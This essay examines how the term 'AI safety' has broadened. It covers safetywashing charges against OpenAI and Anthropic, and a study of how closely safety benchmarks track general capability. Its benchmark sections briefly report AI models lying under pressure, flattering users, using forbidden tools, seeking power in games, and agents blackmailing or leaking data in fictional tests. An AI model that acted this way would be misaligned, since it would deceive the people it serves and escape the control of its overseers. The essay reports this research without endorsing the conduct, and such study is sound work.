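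None of these studies tracks changes in what people mean by "AI safety", and no published study seems to. If the words most closely associated with "safety" in writing about AI had shifted from "robot" and "shutdown" to "toxic" and "content", that would be good evidence of broadening. But measuring these associations averages all of a word's uses together, so it could miss the difference between a period when everyone used "AI safety" vaguely and one when two groups each used it precisely but in different senses.

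### How someone could measure dilution

A better study would start with dated research papers, newspapers, company announcements, government documents and posts from the forums where people discuss extinction. These should go back to around 2003, when Hibbard used the phrase "AI safety" in an email. The researchers would randomly sample passages containing the phrase from each source and year, remove the dates and names, and have several people judge which harms each writer had in mind. The judges could choose from the six test cases or mark the harm as unclear. They would probably mark many passages unclear, since 37% of the safety abstracts in Silva and Oduro's study mention no harm.

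Researchers could measure broadening by calculating the effective number of meanings, 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of passages about harm *i*. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the passages in 2014 concern catastrophes and 20% concern everyday accidents. The effective number is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5. If the shares in 2024 are 30% catastrophes, 30% harm to chatbot users, 20% accidents and 20% bias, the phrase has broadened, and the effective number is 1/(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or about 3.8.

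One way to measure dilution would be to test whether the phrase still helps its earlier users find each other's work. In the example, if someone searched for "AI safety" to find work on catastrophes, 80% of the results would have been relevant in 2014 but only 30% in 2024, so the phrase has become a worse filter. But if the number of results had grown from 50 to 3,000, the searcher would now have 900 relevant texts instead of 40. People might reasonably disagree about whether this change is a loss.

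The researchers should run the same test for safety engineers. They could also compare how often people writing about extinction now add "existential" or "catastrophic" with how often such writers added "AGI" or "long-term" a decade ago.

Researchers would have to keep the results for each source separate. Suppose newspapers have always used "AI safety" for any harm from AI, and forum members have always used it for extinction. If newspapers then publish ten times as many articles about AI safety, the average meaning across all the texts will broaden even though nobody has changed how they use the phrase. A forum member who reads only the forum wouldn't notice the change, but one explaining work on extinction risk to a newspaper reader would have a harder time.

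A rough version of the study would take little work. The data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* are public and already include a label for every paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general work. A researcher could select the abstracts that contain "AI safety" and track how their distribution across the four classes changes from year to year. Because the data begin in 2019, this would show any change around the release of ChatGPT, but not whether the meaning had already broadened in 2016.

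## The charge that companies use "safety" for show

In July 2022 a contributor to LessWrong explained a new word, "safetywashing", for misleadingly presenting a company or project as better for AI alignment than it is. The contributor compared it to greenwashing, using the example of the oil company Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the butterflies and many millions of dollars on television advertisements that feature them. The contributor expected more safetywashing as money and attention flowed into the field.

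The post's example from AI was a new company that planned to train models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The contributor understood the company's argument to be that the work would involve collecting feedback about what people prefer. The contributor guessed that the project did more harm than good, but knew about it only from the company's website.

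Greenwashing can still do some good. Hotels that ask guests to reuse towels save on laundry, and the contributor guessed that the signs also help the environment slightly. A company can therefore be safetywashing even if its safety work is useful, though profit from that work isn't enough to prove the charge.

A few months later, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed several forms of safetywashing. A company might:

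- choose an approach to safety because it is convenient
- talk about "safety" but mean other things the public might want, such as a model that is unbiased and not hateful
- start a safety team and feature it in publicity, but give it little power
- promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy

Of these tactics, only switching between meanings of "safety" depends on how broad the word is. A company could set up a powerless safety team even if everyone agreed on a definition. Calling the worries crazy hardly seems like safety-washing, since the company isn't pretending to share them.

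The term "safety-washing" may be older than either post. One reader recalled hearing it often while working in AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. The LessWrong contributor had searched for the term before writing and found little. If the reader's memory is right, people who studied present-day harms were accusing companies of abusing the word "safety" four years before people worried about extinction made the same complaint. Researchers have since also applied "safetywashing" to benchmarks on which a model can score better simply by being more capable.

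### What an accuser has to show

To prove the charge, a critic has to show that a company claimed to be doing something for safety, that its audience understood the claim in a particular way, and that what the company did falls short of what the audience understood.

Suppose a company has 100 people in its safety department. Ninety write and enforce content rules, and ten study how to keep advanced models under control. A legislator asks the chief executive what the company is doing to prevent human extinction, and the chief executive replies, "We have 100 people working on safety." The reply is true, but the legislator will probably overestimate the number of people working to prevent extinction by a factor of ten. The same reply would be only slightly misleading to an advertiser who had asked about offensive pictures.

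A broad term makes this easy. If "safety" meant only preventing extinction, the chief executive would have had to lie to create the same impression. The company can also increase its safety headcount cheaply by hiring people to work on content, and outsiders may struggle to separate that work from work on preventing extinction because refusal training serves both.

A company can use "safety" broadly without safetywashing. It uses the term honestly if it publishes its definition and sticks to it, even if other people prefer a narrower one. The chief executive would have misled nobody by saying that 90 of the 100 work on content. In 2023 the British government defined AI safety as covering every kind of harm, and it published that definition.

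Researchers who work on present-day harms have reason to fear the accusation. One reader of the Forum post described a researcher who expects AI to cause harms ranging from more sexism to many deaths from faulty diagnoses or weapons, but finds the arguments for extinction risk flimsy. This researcher works on the harms that seem real and calls the work AI safety. The reader shared this view and worried that the new word would become a "bludgeon" against anyone who favored a different approach. Critics of greenwashing can measure a company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI company's approach to safety is right.

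The post's writer accepted that the word could be used to attack people, but thought motives still differed. One developer might remove sexist output as practice for controlling more dangerous systems, and another because they care about sexism. A third might find extinction too hard, work on sexism because it is easier, and let people believe the larger problem is under control. Only the third is safetywashing, and the reader's imaginary researcher does not resemble that developer. But outsiders can rarely see motives, so the charge is easiest to test when a company has promised something specific.

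### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warns of human extinction and makes an unusually specific pledge to spend a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then on the problem over four years. The announcement says this work is in addition to OpenAI's existing work on bias, misuse, addiction and the safety of current models, so the pledge clearly didn't refer to content filters.

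Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that amount. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

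A later *New Yorker* article, quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reported that the real figure was between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on or closely with the team. One researcher added that most of it came from the oldest chips. Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". According to the article, when he complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

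The 1% to 2% is not directly comparable with the 20%, which was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it had promised 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. Five units would be only 2% of the company's total use if that grew to 250 units a year. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect equal yearly shares or small amounts followed by a large final allocation. But Kahn's sources used the right baseline, the compute secured by July 2023, and still found that the team had received far too little. OpenAI also disbanded the team, so it could not receive a large allocation in the fourth year.

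OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon said that the alignment team was one of the company's largest research programmes, had among the most compute, and did similar work to Superalignment. This is a partial defence, because OpenAI's 2023 pledge was to work on the problem, not to a particular team, and the company had expected many teams to contribute, but roon gave no figures. Mowshowitz thinks the work is worth doing but that most of it improves current models and was never a plausible way to align a superintelligence.

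The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is strong, though much of it comes from anonymous sources. It is harder to know whether OpenAI made the promise for show. Murati's reported remark suggests that at least one executive never expected to keep it. But five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman was reinstated. Internal politics may therefore have ended a sincere plan. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

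A narrower term than "safety" would not have stopped companies from using it for show. One reader of the Forum post complained of "existential safety washing", in which people who fear extinction are too easily reassured because a company employs a team to prevent it. *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?* recommends ignoring OpenAI's statements and judging only its actions.

### Promises with exits

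OpenAI and Anthropic have also published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and both have changed them.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "stronger requirements" but says the company may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

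OpenAI also openly removed persuasion from the framework, one of its main safety policies, saying it would address this risk through its rules for models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) described this as a move from mandatory to voluntary testing for disinformation that could undermine democracy. The framework now covers only risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm is instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow decline in voters' trust would probably not qualify.

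Anthropic's change is a better test of the charge, because many people believed the company had promised more than it had. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment" not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe enough.

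But a footnote contained an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and failed to correct that impression.

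In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that if it stopped while others went on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some of its stronger promises into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

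Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to play down the extra risk. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest that it was unlikely to keep the promise. That is a fair defence against the charge of safety-washing, because Anthropic now claims less. But weakening a promise to match the company's conduct doesn't make anyone safer, and Williams and Freund worry that others will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

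### Anthropic's slowdown

The dispute sharpened in autumn 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. In early November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two company documents dated a day apart. On 9 November the company wrote in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out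 that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But an investor who read only the second document and a customer who read only the first would get different ideas of how close the danger was.

At the end of the month Anthropic took two steps that put it at some disadvantage. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. The pause probably hurt Anthropic less than it would have a month earlier, because it had just released Mythos 5.2.

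Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the company's record by arguing that it can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports examples he had given in October, including holding back an earlier Mythos model for four months and refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control. In his essay, Amodei still considers a complete stop neither possible nor desirable.

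Most of the criticism that followed was that Anthropic had done too little, not that it was pretending. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who posts as So8res, came closer to alleging washing in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), which objects to how the company communicates. In September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a television interview whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to a researcher who had recently resigned, and came closest to answering when he put the chance of things going wrong at "not all that high". If Amodei privately thinks the danger is greater than he suggested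 to viewers, the interview fits the charge better than the six-week delay does.

### The charge that companies exaggerate the danger

Other critics say that AI executives talk up the risk of catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful, attracts money and talent, and encourages governments to write rules that suit established companies.

OpenAI's early history gives the charge some support. According to the *New Yorker*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said the government would have to give OpenAI billions of dollars to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised one official he would follow up but never did. Altman does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. Fear of dangerous AI in the wrong hands also helped OpenAI recruit people,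 some of whom took large pay cuts.

Altman's writing about AI became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In 2015 he wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. In 2025 he wrote that "We'll all get better stuff". A participant in a Forum discussion thought his conduct was what one would expect of someone who played up extinction to win funding and then played it down once it was bad for business.

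The claim about favourable rules is weaker for OpenAI. Mowshowitz describes Altman calling for regulation in public while the company quietly lobbied against bills containing much of what he had asked for. A company that frightened legislators to get rules would presumably support them. The claim is more plausible for Anthropic. In October 2026 somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. One federal law is easier for a company to follow than many state ones, but this doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger the bill addressed.

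Companies also did not invent the fear of extinction. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about superintelligence in 2003, when neither was selling a chatbot. Most companies would not attract customers by warning that their product might kill everyone, although an investor could conclude that anything so dangerous must be very powerful.

An executive's motive doesn't determine whether a warning is true, and sometimes there is better evidence. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it was working with leading security firms to repair thousands of previously unknown software flaws that the model had found, which is evidence against the cynical view that the decision was a publicity stunt. Showing exaggeration would require something like an internal memo in which executives rated the danger much lower than they did in public.

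A company might also stress catastrophe to recruits and investors who are excited by power, while reassuring customers and television audiences. Comparing what the same executive tells different audiences in the same month would test for this better than counting how often the company mentions extinction.

### X-risk sheets, scorecards and audits

One proposed remedy for research papers is the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for authors who claim that their work reduces existential risk. They have to explain how it does so and give evidence that they are not merely making AI more capable. The researchers who proposed the sheets began adding them to their own papers.

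A critic on LessWrong compared the sheets with the ethics forms that psychology undergraduates fill in before running a study. Most students, the critic said, did what they had already planned and adjusted the form just before the deadline. The critic's example was a forecasting paper whose sheet argued that better predictions would help leaders handle AI. After about two years on a similar project, the critic had decided that it didn't really matter for alignment. The critic objected that almost any paper could qualify with an argument that general, and that the sheets might encourage researchers to write about safety even when they had nothing to say about it.

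A colleague of the lead proposer replied that without a sheet, the same authors would still tell funders that their work was about safety, but would tell each funder something different. A written answer gives critics a fixed claim to challenge. The colleague wanted sheets only from people who claim to work on AI safety or want money for it, and admitted that the sheets would be useless if funders only checked that every box was filled in. The critic's complaint somewhat supports this reply, since the sheet gave the critic a specific argument to attack.

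Outside groups can also examine companies directly. In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files". According to Fortune (2025), it used legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question the company's leadership and commitment to safety. Such reports depend on what information becomes public. When Kahn wrote about the Superalignment team, departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he would fix it.

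Scorecards that reduce a company's record to one grade can hide large differences between kinds of safety. Suppose a company scores 90 out of 100 for content rules, 90 for protecting children, 90 for privacy and 10 for preventing loss of control. Its average of 70 is higher than that of a rival that scores 60 on everything, but a reader worried about extinction would care most about the score for preventing loss of control.

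Companies can also weaken the standards themselves. One reader of the Forum post had studied the Fair Trade movement and found that when large companies joined, existing standards became less strict and competing certificates multiplied, many of which had low requirements.

Audits could reveal more, because an auditor can see what a company has not published. Anthropic's reporting still relies heavily on its own judgement, and Williams and Freund say the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". Its February 2026 policy requires an outsider to review a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has removed a lot from the public version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of one of its risk assessments.

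Anthropic does follow up on some of its goals. It planned to build, by January 2027, a way of finding holes in its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early, though the company itself set the goal, chose the comparison and announced the result.

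Amodei has since let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and he wants a law to require this of other companies. These evaluators could discover that a safety team's requests for chips were going unanswered. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it, and evaluators who hope to stay may be reluctant to embarrass it.

Auditors also need a promise they can check. OpenAI pledged the Superalignment team a share of its compute over four years, so an accountant would have had to wait until July 2027 to report a shortfall. If it had pledged a fixed number of chip-hours every quarter, the accountant could have reported one by October 2023.

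## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Companies often cite benchmark scores as evidence that a new model is safer than the old one, but that evidence is weak if the score would have risen anyway as models became more capable. For example, a model that knows more will give fewer false answers, and its maker can advertise the improvement as progress on honesty. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how many safety benchmarks have this problem. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean passing off gains in general ability as safety research.

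### A capability score and a rank correlation

Ren and colleagues began with a table of 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Scores are more spread out on some tests than on others, so the researchers standardised each test's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 1 on any test then means one standard deviation above the models' average.

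Each model's single capability score is its score on the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If there were only two tests, and the same models tended to do well on both, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both tests would score about 1.4.

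This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the group's post about the study, a co-author suspected that a plain average would have led to very similar findings.

The last step compared each safety benchmark with the capability score using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the models' rank order. Suppose five models are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

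| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Here it is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24), or 0.9, on a scale from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. On a benchmark like this, a company could raise its safety score by replacing model B with model E, even if it had done no safety work.

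### Results for the models of 2024

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. They call any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

The table gives some of their results for chat models. They arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

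| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
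| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

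Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. Two of the benchmarks, QuALITY and GPQA, don't look like safety tests, but researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena test alignment in the sense of giving people answers they like, and people like competent answers. The high correlations show that these two benchmarks distinguish poorly between alignment and competence. They don't prove that a more capable system will pursue the goals people intend.

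Small differences in the table mean little, and the 40% line is a rough guide. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 33% would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −6% to 64%. The uncertainty is probably greater here, because eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

Similar safety benchmarks can correlate with general capabilities in opposite directions. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, while MACHIAVELLI records how it acts in a game. For BBQ, a test of bias, the correlation is 76.8% on questions where the passage supplies the answer and −37.3% on ambiguous ones, where the model should decline to guess. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the correlation rather than infer it from a benchmark's purpose.

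A formula for measuring calibration, for example, can mix safety with ability. A model is well calibrated if, say, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a calibrated model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and assigns 90% confidence to every answer. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. An overconfident model answers 95% correctly and assigns 100% confidence to every answer, so its score is 0.95 × 0² + 0.05 × 1² = 0.05. The overconfident model gets the better, lower score because the formula also rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a broad knowledge test, while a measure of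 calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

### A definition based on measurement

Ren and colleagues use these results to define AI safety within machine learning as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also want researchers to focus on problems that will not be solved just by making models larger.

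This definition sorts research projects, whereas the six test cases are harms. Two projects that address the same harm can fall on opposite sides.

Most work to stop a self-driving car from hitting a pedestrian would probably count as capabilities research, because a generally better vision model should also be better at spotting a pedestrian in odd light. Among vision models, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. Protecting the car from images altered to fool it would count as safety research, because resistance to one such attack had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy. A safety engineer would find this strange, since the work classed as capabilities research would probably save more pedestrians.

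Work on the bank's unfair loans counts as safety research under the study's definition, because Discrim-Eval includes loan decisions and its correlation is below the 40% line. Most of the study's authors were at the Center for AI Safety, an organisation best known for warning about extinction, yet their definition includes a harm that people who want "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe usually leave out.

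None of the study's benchmarks covers teenage depression. But the more capable models of 2024 were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so research to stop a chatbot from agreeing with a teenager's bleakest thoughts would count as safety research. The study doesn't cover image generators either. A more capable one might portray America's founding fathers accurately without help, in which case research to prevent pictures that show them as a diverse group would count as capabilities research.

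Research to stop a model from helping a novice make a pathogen clearly counts as safety research, because more capable models know more about dangerous biology. Research on systems that escape control probably counts too, although power-seeking in a text adventure is weak evidence of whether a system would resist being shut down.

The definition therefore matches neither the broad use of "AI safety" nor the catastrophic one. Its wording is also slightly inaccurate. WMDP is a knowledge test with inverted scores, so a correlation of −87.5% means that it tracks capability very closely. It resists safetywashing because a larger model gets a worse score, not because it is separable from capability. "Not improved by capability alone" would describe the intended meaning better.

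### Real improvements and misleading correlations

A more capable model may be safer in some respects, and Ren and colleagues agree that such systems are less likely to cause random accidents. But they argue that these improvements will happen anyway, so safety researchers should work on other problems. They add that the same gains in ability make a model more useful to someone who wants a weapon, so total risk won't necessarily fall.

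That advice is sensible for a funder, but a hospital choosing between two models needs to know which makes fewer dangerous mistakes, regardless of whether safety research or more computing power made it better. The definition covers what counts as safety research but not what counts as a safe product.

Under this definition, successful safety research can also stop counting as safety research. Suppose someone invents a training method that makes models honest and works better on larger ones. If every developer adopts it, honesty will start to rise with capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes the ideal as finding training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. The paper also predicts that the boundaries will move. TruthfulQA scores seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models, and it predicts the same change for sycophancy.

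A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that graded models by tossing a coin would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, but researchers who follow their advice could still choose worse measures.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what an AI agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model labels correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge, but a model could get a perfect score on this measure by calling every record safe. That model would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages performance on harmless and unsafe records. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, so choosing a measure only for its low correlation would mean choosing the one that is easier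 to cheat.

R-Judge's official measure, F1, has the opposite weakness. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested.

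Correlations across existing models also can't show what a particular method would do. A reader of the group's post pointed out that more capable models usually came out later, when developers had more safety techniques to apply. Capability and safety could therefore rise together even if neither caused the other. The reader added that the negative correlation for weapons could turn positive if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, and that someone could lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

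The co-author agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques, but called them a "practical starting point" for deciding which problems will remain as models grow. The co-author thought the method made the most sense among similarly trained models.

Some later results show how easily a raw correlation can mislead. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks, a correlation of −0.47. With the averages for each model and each language removed, the correlation was −0.03. Wang and colleagues thought they saw a trade-off between two safety benchmarks when the correlation across seven models was −0.64, but across 18 models it was 0.02.

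A better way to test a safety method is to apply it to one model and compare the results before and after. Even the Brier score can work well in this test if the model's accuracy stays the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring researchers to use the same model would be enough, because researchers have often ignored such rules once a benchmark became popular. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability.

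### Tests of newer models

Several of the same researchers built a benchmark of that kind. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes. The researchers first give a model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. They then establish what it believes by asking about the same fact three times without pressure, and compare the answers. A model that states a false belief loses marks for accuracy but not for honesty. Across 27 models, the correlation with the computing power used in training was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

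*PropensityBench* (2025) separates inclination from ability in another way. The model gets a permitted tool and a forbidden one, both supposedly able to complete its task. The permitted tool always returns an error, and messages put the model under growing pressure to finish.

The premise that one capability score explains most differences between models has held up. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variation among recent leading models. This supports using a single score as a summary, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis is not a testable model of the data.

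The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks for the same concept, although the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

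The result for bias differs from the one in 2024, when the main bias benchmarks had low correlations. The choice of score may partly explain the difference. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ behaves more like a measure of reasoning than of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of sexist bias or because it reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

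How researchers score a test also matters. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. They don't take weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof of bad design, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for separate components of safety in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, and models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse innocent ones more often. The contextual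 harm factor is less certain because the two benchmarks that define it both score answers by searching for set phrases, so it may partly reflect the scoring method.

There is reason to distrust any single safety score. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index averages six tests into one number from 0 to 100, according to the center's AI Safety Newsletter. The tests include MASK, MACHIAVELLI and resistance to jailbreaks, so the index follows the advice to measure safety separately from capability. But the average can hide a weakness, such as more frequent lying, just as a company's overall grade on a scorecard can.

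Newer work on AI agents supports the distinction between knowing what is safe and doing it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several benchmarks on which agents recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. In the study by Wang and colleagues, models with more general knowledge tended to be better at completing customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

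At the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, researchers presented a "Safety Washing Index", a rubric for auditors based on five ways tests can make a model look safer than it is. It does not replicate the 2024 study. The abstract of *Safety Washing* uses "safety washing" to mean any systematic overestimate of a language model's safety by current tests, and presents the term as new. Safety washing in this sense can occur without anyone making a false claim.

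## New words for the catastrophic meaning

People who work to prevent AI from causing human extinction have often wanted a name that clearly distinguishes their work from making chatbots polite. They have tried "AGI safety", "AI alignment", "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism".

### "AGI safety"

MIRI was writing about "AGI safety engineering" by 2014, before most of the complaints about dilution. It is unclear who first used "AGI safety". Its early users at MIRI wanted to sound like engineers, and "AGI" also helped by excluding narrow AI such as spellcheckers.

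One researcher who still uses the term "AGI safety" defines it as making sure that AGIs don't kill everyone by accident, meaning against their designers' wishes. If an evil person used an AGI to kill everyone on purpose, this would still count as successful AGI safety. The researcher admits that this sounds odd, but points out that nuclear weapons safety doesn't cover a deliberate, authorised launch either. This definition covers a system that escapes human control, but not a novice who releases a pathogen with an AI's help, however many people die.

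"AGI safety" is only as precise as "AGI". A critic of the people worried about extinction notes in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* that "AGI" can mean anything from a practically omniscient machine to "chatbots which usually don't hallucinate". Under the loosest meaning, a chatbot that deepens a teenager's depression is already an AGI safety problem. Even a strict meaning may not keep the term narrow for long. Once companies sell AGI as a product, "AGI safety" could also cover its effects on teenage users and the embarrassing pictures it generates.

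### How "alignment" broadened

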